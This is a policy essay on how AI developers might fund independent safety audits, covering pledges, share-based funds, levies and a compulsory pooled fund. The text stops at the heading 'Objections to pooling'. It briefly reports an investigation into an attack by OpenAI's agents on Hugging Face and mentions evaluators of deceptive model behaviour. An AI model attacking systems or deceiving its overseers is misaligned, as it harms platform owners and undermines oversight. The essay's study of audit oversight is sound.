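# Setting Aside AI Company Revenue for Independent Safety Audits: How Commitments Are Structured and Enforced

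## What it means to earmark AI revenue for safety audits

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They earn money by letting people and businesses use those models. An earmark is a rule that reserves money from a particular source for a stated purpose, as a government might reserve a fuel duty for roads. Earmarking AI revenue for safety audits means deciding in advance that part of a developer's revenue will pay outsiders to check whether its systems are as safe as it claims.

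Safety audits are currently funded case by case. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), developers choose their own evaluators and pay for the evaluations. Philanthropists support much of the rest. An earmark would replace these separate decisions with a standing commitment to fund audits from revenue.

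### What an audit examines, and why it costs money

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a process in which a third party verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The third party does both with "deep, secure access to non-public information". This access separates an audit from the testing that any academic or customer can do on a public product.

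The auditor looks for four kinds of problems: deliberate misuse of a system, such as for a cyberattack; unintended behavior by the system; theft or sabotage of the model or user data; and wider social effects such as addiction. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to examine the whole company, not only the model, because even an unreleased model can do harm inside the company. So besides running tests, the auditor may read incident reports and decision logs, interview staff, and try a version of the model without its safeguards.

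An audit costs more when the auditor takes less on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance and attaches "very high uncertainty" to all its cost estimates for them. At the lowest level, a small team works for a few weeks and accepts most of what the company tells it, for roughly $300,000 to $600,000. At the second, auditors spend months gathering their own evidence, for around $1 million or more. They might rerun the company's internal tests and confirm that it followed its own rules before a release. The top two levels require continuous access and could cost several million dollars a year, but in January 2026 the paper described one as very difficult and the other as infeasible.

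Much of the money goes on people. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI, the nonprofit Miles Brundage founded to promote such audits, set out to raise $13 million for 14 staff and two years of operations, or about $460,000 per person per year including overheads. AVERI does not conduct audits, so this rate is only a rough guide. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour by models, is placing a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That is two person-years of work, which at AVERI's rate would cost a little over $900,000, close to the estimate for an audit lasting several months.

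Computing for an audit can cost as much as a small audit team. Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the nonprofit METR used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text developers use to meter model use, in one investigation into an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI paid for them. Secure access adds further expense for monitored laptops, rooms on company premises, and test environments where the auditor cannot copy the model and the company cannot watch the tests. The developer bears part of this expense.

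Auditors also have costs between audits. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of evaluation capacity in African settings, found no organisation that combined dedicated computing, a permanent team and a mandate of several years. Kenya's AI safety institute had the team and the mandate, but no publicly documented dedicated computing. The study concludes that project grants can produce a good single evaluation but leave nobody in place to check the next version of the system. Auditors anywhere face the same problem of paying permanent staff, which is probably the best practical reason for committing money in advance.

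Auditors also need enough time with a model, which funding alone does not guarantee. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A larger budget would not have given SecureBio more time, because OpenAI decided how long it had access.

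### From a customer's payment to an auditor's invoice

Suppose an AI developer commits 0.1% of customers' payments for its model to safety audits, a rate chosen only for illustration. If a law firm pays one dollar, a tenth of a cent is earmarked for audits, so the developer needs $1 billion of sales to cover a single $1 million audit. Between the law firm's payment and the auditor's invoice, somebody has to make several decisions that are easy to confuse.

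One decision is the base, meaning the quantity to which the percentage applies. A commitment of "0.1% of licence income" would not cover the law firm's dollar if the developer books it as usage income.

Someone then has to hold the tenth of a cent until an auditor earns it. If the developer keeps it in its own account, managers can reassign it to other uses, and creditors can normally claim it if the developer goes bankrupt. Ring-fencing the money, which means keeping it in a separate account or legal entity, guards against these risks to varying degrees. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, an outside body that hears appeals over the company's content decisions. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still depends on Meta to refill the trust. A fund administrator, a body outside any one company that collects money from several of them,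 could also hold the money.

The party that pays for an audit need not be the one that picks the auditor. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to undergo a review by a "skilled person". The firm always pays, but the authority may appoint the reviewer itself. Whoever picks the auditor also tends to set the scope of the work. When OpenAI announced four outside assessors in November 2026, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR of "very narrow scopes to their access" and noted that none of them could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Brundage and colleagues treat the source of payment as part of the quality of the evidence, and their third assurance level requires that someone other than the audited company pay.

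There also has to be a rule for when an auditor can send an invoice. More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which states that evaluators should accept no payment contingent on their findings. One way to meet that condition is to pay by milestone, for instance on delivery of the evidence and again on delivery of the report. Some of the tenth of a cent will never reach an auditor, since any fund has to pay for its own administration and will probably keep a reserve for repeat tests.

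If a company stops making the payments, only someone with standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim before a court, can sue to enforce them. A party to a signed contract has standing, as does a public agency that a statute empowers to collect the money, but an auditor who was relying on the company's public promise usually does not.

### What could be charged

A developer takes in money through at least four sorts of transaction, and they behave differently as sources for an audit budget.

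The sale of an AI system brings in one payment, at a price stated in the contract. But AI systems change constantly, and according to Brundage and colleagues, an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so a charge on a single sale would have to pay for checks that continue long after it. Licensing a model, where a customer pays for the right to run it or build on it, is a better source of audit funding because the payments recur and the contract already has two parties who could write an audit share into it.

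A levy on metered usage, which is charged per token, would grow with the amount of work the models do. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would put an excise tax on tokens and spend the proceeds on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, rather than on audits. The bill shows that legislators regard tokens as something they could tax.

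Money a company raises by selling its own shares does not count as revenue in accounting, because investors are buying part of the company and not its product. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that it had raised $65 billion from investors, and its run-rate revenue (a year's sales at the current pace) passed $47 billion the same month. A promise of "a share of revenue" would not have covered the $65 billion.

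A charge on any of these transactions does not cover models that a developer uses only internally, because no customer pays for them. This is a problem because an audit should also examine internal use.

Proposed legislation can also use revenue as a threshold for deciding which developers must follow the rules, without charging them a percentage of it. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises it, would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion.

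### Pledge, contractual share, fee, levy, tax

The same tenth of a cent could leave the developer under five kinds of obligation.

| Kind | Where the duty comes from | What fixes the amount | Who can act if payment stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | The company's own announcement | The company, which can revise it | Usually nobody in court, though staff, customers and the press can object |
| Contractual share | A signed agreement | A percentage in the agreement | The other party to the agreement |
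| Cost-recovery fee | A law, or a regulator acting under one | The cost of a service to the payer | The agency that provides the service |
| Levy | A law that covers a class of companies | A formula, which need not track the payer's own use of any service | The body with legal power to collect it |
| General tax | Tax law | A rate that the legislature sets | The tax authority, but nobody can insist that the money go to audits |

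The everyday names for these payments do not match the table's categories. The fees that American drug companies have paid since 1992 to fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trial results are cost-recovery fees in the table's sense. The "accounting support fee" that funds the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of public companies, is closer to a levy, because companies owe it for belonging to a class named in the law. This fee pays for the overseer and not for the audits, which matters to anyone who wants to copy it. The token tax is a hybrid because it is called a tax but comes with a list of purposes.

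Whoever pays for an AI system can also set aside a contractual share for audits before the developer receives any money. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) asks funders to make independent evaluation a condition of any grant, development loan or procurement contract that pays for an AI system, and to include the cost in the deployment budget.

### What exists so far

News searches up to late November 2026 turn up no AI company that is bound to pay a fixed share of its sales or licence revenue into a fund for safety audits. A private contract could contain such a clause without outsiders knowing, since developers and evaluators usually negotiate their terms in confidence.

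The closest existing arrangements all fall short of earmarking revenue for audits. OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, which gives it outside assessors but commits no fixed share of revenue to them. METR discloses that it takes no payment from AI companies, although it accepts free use of their models. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that includes a voluntary promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, which forces them to spend money on audits but reserves no part of their income. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, as Sultan and Shah reported in October in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake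 to new public benefit fund*. That plan fixes a percentage, but the company has not named audits among the fund's uses.

People who want more auditing disagree about where the money should come from. Some would build on voluntary pledges, which a company can make without waiting for a legislature. Others, including Kalkar and colleagues, want a compulsory pooled fund that would collect money from developers and then choose and pay the auditors itself. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) had earlier suggested a voluntary version of this fund in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let developers pay evaluators directly, provided that the evaluators were on a government registry and the payment did not depend on the results, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Still others prefer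 money from outside the industry, from either taxpayers or philanthropists. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) recommends taxpayer funding. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, sees a problem with philanthropic funding too, because philanthropists have their own ties to the evaluators they support.

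## The case for voluntary company pledges

The simplest argument for voluntary pledges is speed. A legislature that wants AI developers to pay for audits has to agree on a base, a rate and a recipient, and then wait for the law to take effect, whereas a company's board could settle the same questions in one meeting. Some evidence supports this argument. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, but Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched a joint fund for AI safety research in October 2023, the same year they made voluntary safety commitments at the White House.

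The other arguments are about money. If a company pledges a percentage of its revenue, its payments grow as its revenue does. A company also gives up least if it makes the pledge early, when it has little to give away and doesn't know whether it will ever have more.

### Promising money before it exists

*The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI firms commit in advance to donating a significant part of any "extremely large profits" they make. The commitment would take effect only if a firm made profits that it could not earn without "fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI capabilities". The money would go towards benefiting humanity broadly, with particular attention to harms from the AI that produced the windfall.

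A clause of this kind can use bands, as income tax does, so that the percentage rises with profit. Suppose a developer promises nothing on its first $100 billion of yearly profit, 1% of the next $100 billion and 10% of everything above that. It would owe nothing in a year with $50 billion of profit, $500 million in a year with $150 billion, and $11 billion in a year with $300 billion.

On the same numbers, a promise is cheaper if the developer makes it early. If the developer signs when it sees a 1% chance of ever earning $300 billion in a year, the expected cost of the promise for that year is $110 million. If it waits until it has earned the $300 billion, the promise costs $11 billion, and by then it has shareholders who expect to receive that money.

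The low cost explains why a company might not mind signing, but it also needs a positive reason to sign. *Democratising AI* (2023), a paper on the different meanings of that phrase, suggests that taking part lets a developer demonstrate its commitment to the common good. A promise that the company can cancel once the profits arrive demonstrates very little, so a developer that wants credit from its staff, its customers or a government has a reason to give up the power to cancel. *Democratising AI* also presents the clause as a middle way, because of a concern that taxes may not be enough if a few developers end up with monopoly profits.

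The clause would provide money too late for the most important audits, though. An auditor needs to examine a model before its release and while people are using it, but the windfall would arrive only after AI had transformed the economy.

A lower profit trigger would help only a little, because young AI companies can sell a lot and still lose money. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), Anthropic's adjusted operating income was $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with a loss of $1.8 billion a year earlier. If auditors had been promised a share of adjusted operating income, they would have received nothing for the earlier period.

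A windfall promise costs a company little because the money will probably never fall due, but for the same reason an auditor cannot rely on it to hire staff. A pledge of revenue would avoid this problem, though it would cost the company more because payments would start with its first sale. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, so a 0.1% pledge would have produced $16.3 million, enough for about 16 audits at $1 million each.

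### Anthropic's pledge of shares

Pledging shares avoids this difficulty, since shares can be worth a lot before a company makes much profit. In *Investing in the public benefit* (18 October 2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline.

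Anthropic made the announcement a month before its shares began trading. Jay Ritter, who directs the IPO Initiative at the University of Florida, said in an article carried by Boston 25 News that this helped potential investors "know what they're buying". Investors who bought at the offering price of $83 have weak grounds for complaint, because the company had already announced that it intended to give away 5% of itself. Had Anthropic waited until after the offering, its directors would have been asking new shareholders to let the company give away about $70 billion. The argument for promising early therefore applies to shares as well, even though the shares were already valuable in October.

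The fund could also grow faster than the company. Anthropic did not disclose the baseline when it announced the fund, but UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, relaying TechCrunch's reporting, gives it as the offering price and puts the next threshold at about $124.50 a share. If the price reached that level and the board added the 2%, the company's value would have risen by half, while the fund's stake would have more than doubled, from about $70 billion to about $148 billion, leaving aside any new shares the company issued.

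Shares can also fall. Anthropic's closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and dropped 13% on the second, according to *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026). That drop cut the value of a stake of roughly 847 million shares by over $10 billion. A fund of this size could still pay for any plausible number of audits, but if a smaller developer pledged shares, its auditors' budget might change considerably from one quarter to the next.

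It is unclear whether stockholders have approved the transfer. Three days after trading began, Pollard (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic "plans to dedicate" the shares, whereas UA.News reports that the fund has received them. Faisal, who draws on the same TechCrunch estimate, adds that none of the money has yet gone to anyone. Approval is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that companies file before selling shares to the public, a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, so the founders could approve the transfer by themselves if it went to an ordinary vote after the offering.

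The fund would then hold shares, which Faisal identifies as Class N stock. This stock has the same economic rights as Anthropic's ordinary Class A stock but no vote on most matters, so the fund could not use its 5% to press Anthropic's management for better audits. To pay anyone, the fund would have to sell some shares or wait for dividends, and Ritter thought either was possible.

### Could Anthropic's fund pay for audits?

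Anthropic has ruled out only lobbying and political giving as uses of the fund's equity. It says the fund might, for example, make large donations to nonprofits, pay particular groups of people or help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Several evaluators are nonprofits, so a grant to one of them would seem to fit.

One reason to doubt that the fund will become an important source of audit money is that Anthropic keeps AI safety research in the company rather than in the fund, on the grounds that such work has commercial value as well as public benefit. An audit of Claude, Anthropic's main model, also has both, since it reassures customers and protects the public. By Anthropic's reasoning, the company's ordinary budget would probably pay for it.

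The other reason is that Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which is a limited liability company. If the fund paid for an audit of Anthropic, Anthropic would in effect be paying for its own audit, which could not reach the third of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels because that level requires somebody else to pay. METR, which takes no payment from AI companies, would presumably have to refuse the money. The fund could pay for audits of other developers instead, but they would have obvious grounds to object to a rival's money. The fund seems better suited to work that is not about any one company, such as writing audit standards or training auditors.

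Anthropic's employees may be a likelier source of funding. The company matches the shares that employees pledge to charities of their choice, at three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. In its prospectus, it reserved more than 550 million shares to meet these obligations. TechCrunch estimates, according to UA.News, that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's matching could add $53 billion. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of this will go to AI safety research and to groups associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. Many of the people who fund and run AI evaluators are also associated with the movement.

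Evaluators should not budget for this money yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to Pollard, and some of the donations may sit for a while in donor-advised funds. Depending on gifts of Anthropic stock also compromises an evaluator's independence, because it gives the evaluator an interest in Anthropic's share price, even if nobody at Anthropic ever asks it for anything.

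Sultan and Shah reported that these promises total roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares, including the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity. Pollard values the founders' pledge at $112 billion at the offering price. This is more than the fund's sum, and the founders have not tied it to audits either.

### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI has a similar arrangement, though it began as a nonprofit. The nonprofit still controls the business, which is now a public benefit corporation. *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) announced that the nonprofit would also receive a stake in the business worth more than $100 billion. As with Anthropic's fund, the stake grows with the company, so nobody has to renegotiate the amount each year.

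The nonprofit's early grants were much smaller and served other purposes. Taylor described a $50 million initiative for AI literacy and public understanding, community innovation and economic opportunity. In 2026 the nonprofit, by then called the OpenAI Foundation, committed $1 billion to expanding its grantmaking. Boston 25 News describes this commitment in general terms and does not connect it with audits. That is twenty times the earlier initiative but about 1% of a $100 billion stake.

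A nonprofit is a more promising place to hold audit money than a subsidiary, because it exists to serve a public purpose and has no owners to enrich. But the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, and its wealth depends on the company's value. If the foundation paid for an audit of OpenAI, the auditor would have much the same reason to please its funder as if OpenAI had paid directly. The auditor's independence would then depend heavily on who chose it and whether the foundation could cut off its funding.

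### Pooling cash: the AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund, announced in 2023, is the closest that developers have come to voluntarily pooling money for outside evaluation. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), a joint announcement with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, announced over $10 million for the fund from the four companies, two individual donors (Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt) and two charities (the Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation). The total was not yet fully committed, since a footnote explains that the Packard Foundation intended to give but had not formally committed any money.

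The companies appointed an outside body, the Meridian Institute, to run the fund with advice from a committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with experience of making grants. The money was for independent researchers at universities, research institutions and startups. The Institute therefore stood between the donors and the recipients, as an administrator would in a pool for audits, although people from the industry had some influence over the advice it received.

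The fund's main purpose was to support new ways of evaluating models, including techniques for red teaming, in which testers try to make a system do something harmful. Auditors can use this research, but it is not auditing, because a researcher with a grant to develop a test for dangerous capabilities has no right to run it on an unreleased model or to read the developer's incident reports. The companies presented the fund as part of keeping their 2023 White House commitment to help third parties find and report vulnerabilities.

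The AI Safety Fund's initial $10 million was also small, less than AVERI sought for its own first two years. At $1 million each, it would have paid for about ten audits of moderate depth. The founding announcement did not state how much each company was giving or tie the contributions to revenue, and the only further contributions it mentioned were ones the companies expected from other partners. An evaluator could use a grant from the fund to finish a project but could not count on getting another.

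The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 is more closely related to auditing, but its promise to work with an outside auditor does not reserve any money for one. A developer could keep that promise by paying an auditor from its general budget each year, and could choose a smaller audit when money was short.

### How much the giver still decides

The main objection to all of these pledges is that the company still decides what the money is for, when to pay it and how much to pay. Anthropic's fund is the clearest example. In a Boston 25 News article, Brian Mittendorf, who chairs the accounting department at Ohio State University, called the announcement "more of an intention to do things in the future" than a present act. Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but found it hard to discuss "because it's all so abstract". Gary Marcus,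 a longtime critic of the AI industry, accused Anthropic of courting public favour while "holding control and resisting disclosure".

The choice of an LLC gives these complaints some substance. A US private foundation must distribute at least 5% of its endowment's value each year, which would be about $3.5 billion for a $70 billion stake. An LLC has no such duty and has to disclose less. The amount is also uncertain because the 2% additions are at the board's discretion. BusinessToday's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* notes that Anthropic has not explained how it will calculate the milestones, said whether the fund's stake is capped, or published a timetable for distributing money.

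It can even be hard to tell what a pledge adds. Both UA.News and Faisal describe $200 million for studying AI's effects on work as the fund's first commitment. In its own post, Anthropic says it had already committed that money and presents the fund as a way to go further. The company's account is more likely to be right, since it is first-hand and earlier. If reporters can count an old promise towards a new fund within five weeks, an auditor would need proper accounts to tell whether an audit pledge had brought in any additional money.

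Anthropic replies that it needs the flexibility. It chose an LLC over a charity "to give adjustability between different forms of giving", and it argues that the pace of AI progress may call for bolder approaches than it has tried so far. Mittendorf agreed that an LLC can do things a charity cannot, such as make payouts to individuals. The tax rules also slightly strengthen the company's case. Anthropic gets no immediate deduction for the pledge and can claim one only once the donated shares reach a public charity, so it has not collected a tax benefit for a gift it may never make. The company has said it will publish details of the fund's governance and a report on its progress towards its public mission.

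Anthropic could also point to the makeup of its board. According to its prospectus, a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and the company intends the trustees to have no financial stake in it. Most of the directors deciding on the 2% additions would therefore be chosen by trustees who don't gain financially if the board refuses them. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the whole board. However, this difference doesn't help with the fund's spending until Anthropic explains who will control it.

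I think the appeal to flexibility is much stronger for some purposes than for others. Nobody knows how AI will change the labour market, so it makes sense not to fix the details of a response in advance. The need for audits is easier to predict, because developers will keep releasing models and auditors will need permanent staff to check them. Anthropic could commit a thousandth of the fund's stake, about $70 million, to audits through an outside administrator and keep its freedom over the rest. That would be over five times the $13 million that AVERI set out to raise. A defender of voluntary pledges can fairly say that a pledge can include terms like these. A critic can reply that the companies were free to offer them and have not done so. Whether a court would enforce such terms is a separate question.

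Pledges also bind only the companies that choose to make them. A developer that pays for thorough audits bears a cost that its rivals can avoid, and the developers with the most to hide have the least reason to volunteer. Supporters can hope that one company's example will put pressure on the others. A possible example came in October 2026, when Elon Musk, who has mostly avoided traditional philanthropy, pledged to donate some of his own company's shares the day after Anthropic's announcement. The timing does not show that one caused the other, and promising to donate shares is very different from promising to pay for audits.

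## The case for a compulsory pooled fund

A compulsory pooled fund would take two decisions away from AI developers: whether to pay for audits, and whom to hire.

Kalkar and colleagues think developers should pay because they introduce the risks and profit from the products. They cite the economist Steven Shavell's argument that a party doing something risky knows more about the risk than others do, yet may spend too little on understanding or reducing it. A compulsory fee also applies to developers that would never have made a voluntary pledge.

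If developers choose their own auditors, an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a motive to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate bundles of loans. Scholl describes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* how, if someone at one agency doubted that a bundle deserved the top rating, the bank took it to a more compliant agency. An agency that gave a strict rating lost business immediately, while one that gave an overly generous rating faced penalties years later, if at all. The government had certified these agencies, so Scholl doubts that licensing AI auditors would be enough to prevent the same problem.

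AI evaluators already feel some of this pressure. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". They fear losing access as well as money. A fund would therefore solve only the money problem unless the law also gave auditors a right to information.

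Pooling has some support within the industry. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly, but it said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, with a board of independent experts to review models. He likened it to Finra, the industry-funded regulator of American brokerage firms, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

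### A voluntary pool: the AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie took their model from Germany's technical inspection associations, known as TÜV. After a steam boiler explosion killed someone at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded their own association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie wanted AI companies to do something similar before a disaster happened.

Under a July 2025 proposal, each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, estimated at about $10 million to $50 million per company. Capital spending covers long-lived assets such as data centres, so contributions would grow with the pace of development even if sales lagged behind. A $10 million contribution would roughly equal the AI Safety Fund's total funding at its launch.

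The Frontier Model Forum, the industry group behind the AI Safety Fund, would bring the first members together and provide the first money. An independent nonprofit would then run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would select and pay the auditors, judging their eligibility by their record in red teaming and the strength of their internal security. Auditors would have to stop working on a company after a set period, as auditors of UK-listed companies must. Koivula and Tlaie also wanted a protected channel for auditors to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliated against them.

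Sanctions are hard to impose in a voluntary scheme. The nonprofit could expel a company that retaliated, but expulsion would also free it from paying. A developer could leave after a bad audit, or decline to join if it expected one. Kalkar and colleagues see the same weakness in the International Accord, under which clothing brands pay collectively for work on factory safety. Fees follow a sliding scale, but only brands that sign the agreement pay them.

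### How the compulsory version would work

Kalkar and colleagues therefore want legislation to make membership compulsory rather than voluntary. The law would require developers to pay in advance, so a developer that disliked the direction of an audit would have no payment left to withhold. It would also allow the fund to pursue unpaid fees, forbid anyone from suppressing an auditor's concerns, and set rules in advance for refunds, unused balances and insolvency.

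The design separates the power to license auditors from the power to hire them. An oversight body would license the auditors, which Kalkar and colleagues call independent verification organizations (IVOs). It would also review the quality of their work but would not conduct audits. A fund administrator would collect the fees, assign the auditors and pay them. The administrator would sit inside the oversight body for efficiency but have its own governance, with no role for developers or auditors.

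A publicly accountable body would approve the fund's budget and fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, does the same for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Independent accountants would check the fund's books every year and publish the results.

Fees would depend on the expected work and not directly on revenue. The administrator would set fee bands according to the model family, how much a model had changed, the access auditors needed and how complex the assessment was. A sliding scale would keep fees proportionate for firms of different sizes. This would be closer to a cost-recovery fee than to a fixed share of sales, so a developer's fees would not automatically double when its revenue did.

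The administrator would divide the money among five accounts.

| Account | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| Core verification | Audits and the monitoring that goes with them |
| Protected reserve | Repeat tests, incident response and second opinions |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Time-limited grants for training, proficiency tests and reusable methods |
| Public reporting | Published summaries of findings across many audits |
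| Administration and oversight | Assigning work, security, appeals, financial audits and performance reviews |

Neither the companies that pay into the fund nor the original auditor could veto spending from the protected reserve, because they have the most to lose from a second review and could otherwise block it.

Much of what a compulsory pooled fund needs does not exist yet, and the voluntary White House accord cannot provide it. The Illinois audit law could be a starting point because it requires auditors to be financially independent of frontier developers, and a pooled fund would be one way to meet that requirement.

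### One audit, from fee notice to final payment

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in June, and the law requires an audit of it. The steps below follow Kalkar and colleagues, but the dates and sums are invented.

In January, the administrator places the model in a workload band and sends the developer a notice for $1.2 million, of which $1 million is for the audit and $200,000 is for the fund's other accounts. The developer has to pay before the work starts. Kalkar and colleagues set aside money for appeals but do not list the grounds on which a developer could contest its fee. A law would need to list them, since a dispute over how much a model had changed could greatly affect the fee.

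The administrator then invites bids. The developer can give technical advice on the invitation, such as which test environments would work, but has no vote on the award. Three auditors submit plans stating the question they will answer, the model version, their methods and the evidence they need. One bids $700,000 but has no secure facilities, so an allocation committee rejects its bid before comparing prices. The other two bid $950,000 and $1 million. The committee chooses the $1 million bid because the oversight body has rated that auditor's past work more highly.

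The developer could challenge the choice of auditor if it had evidence of a conflict of interest or a gap in qualifications, such as a lead evaluator who owns shares in a rival or a team in which nobody knows enough biology. It could not reject the auditor for writing a harsh report on its previous model, and it could not name a replacement.

The auditor next asks for the developer's incident logs, and the oversight body confirms that the request is proportionate. The developer objects that the logs contain customers' data and offers redacted copies. It is allowed to propose an alternative, but if the two sides cannot agree, an arbitration authority makes a binding decision. If the developer still fails to produce the logs, the auditor can report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the developer cannot pass the audit by withholding information.

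The administrator pays $300,000 when the auditor finishes collecting data and another $300,000 when it delivers a package of evidence that others can inspect. In its final report, the auditor concludes that the model's safeguards fail against one kind of cyberattack. The developer can fix the fault and have the auditor retest the model, or explain why it thinks the finding is wrong. If it disputes the finding, a panel of other licensed auditors, paid from the protected reserve, reviews the dispute. Anything unresolved stays in the record. The developer cannot keep the full report from the oversight body or prevent a public statement of the audit's scope, result and limitations.

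The auditor receives the last $400,000 if certified evaluators did the work and the auditor followed its plan or justified any changes. The payment is the same if the report is clean. Kalkar and colleagues also rule out paying auditors more for finding more failures, because that would give them a reason to exaggerate.

The administrator can release the money without seeing the findings, and Kalkar and colleagues warn that seeing them could make it less impartial. But the administrator also selects the panel that reviews disputed findings, so it would at least learn which auditors' reports provoke disputes, and it might prefer to hire auditors whose reports provoke fewer.

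Kalkar and colleagues treat audit findings as evidence for regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to act on. The audit itself would not decide whether the developer could release the model in June. Unless some other rule prevented it, the developer could release a model with a serious unresolved fault, though the audit result would be on public record.

Delay could be a serious problem. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's model releases at about two months, and the bidding, the challenge and the arbitration could use up most of that time before testing had properly begun. The administrator could avoid some of the delay by appointing an auditor to a whole family of models for a year, but this would let the auditor and the developer become more familiar with each other.

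### What the research supports

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, reviewed research on audits in other fields and concluded that companies should ideally neither choose their auditors nor pay them directly. They saw significant benefits in having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or in paying auditors from a central fund. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to pick lenient ones, and researchers have found similar behaviour in credit ratings, supply-chain audits and accounting. The most direct evidence for a pool comes from a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool.

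None of the 13 existing audit systems in their survey had a central body that hired private auditors on a company's behalf. The audited party chose and paid the auditor in every system that used private auditors, including those for organic food and children's products. Whenever a regulator made the choice, as with nursing home inspections, the auditors were public. The survey did not cover all the world's audit systems, but it suggests that legislators would have few working examples of such a fund to copy.

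Each precedent that Kalkar and colleagues cite supplies only part of the design. The Health Effects Institute, for instance, studies the effects of air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Committees independent of the sponsors evaluate its projects. The institute is a good example of how to prevent industry funding from influencing scientific judgments, but it produces general research and does not audit individual carmakers. A carmaker has less reason to interfere with a study of air pollution than an AI developer has to interfere with a report on its own unreleased model.

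In the appendix on payment in *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the audited company pay, including insurers, pools run by regulators, industry-wide levies and payments from business customers in high-stakes sectors. They think even a small levy could in some cases support a substantial expansion of auditing. But they admit that empirical evidence on these alternatives is limited, and recommend further research instead of a particular model. Kalkar and colleagues, writing ten months later, were more confident, but their case for the pool rests mostly on analogies with other industries rather than new evidence about AI.

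Brundage and colleagues single out insurers and regulators as promising payers because they would want accuracy more than a satisfied client. An insurer loses money if an audit misses a danger, but a fund administrator would not. Pooling would therefore remove the auditor's reason to please the developer without giving anyone a financial reason to get the answer right. Kalkar and colleagues rely on quality reviews to provide that reason. An auditor would have to redo unsupported work at its own expense and could lose its licence after serious or repeated failures.

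### Objections to pooling

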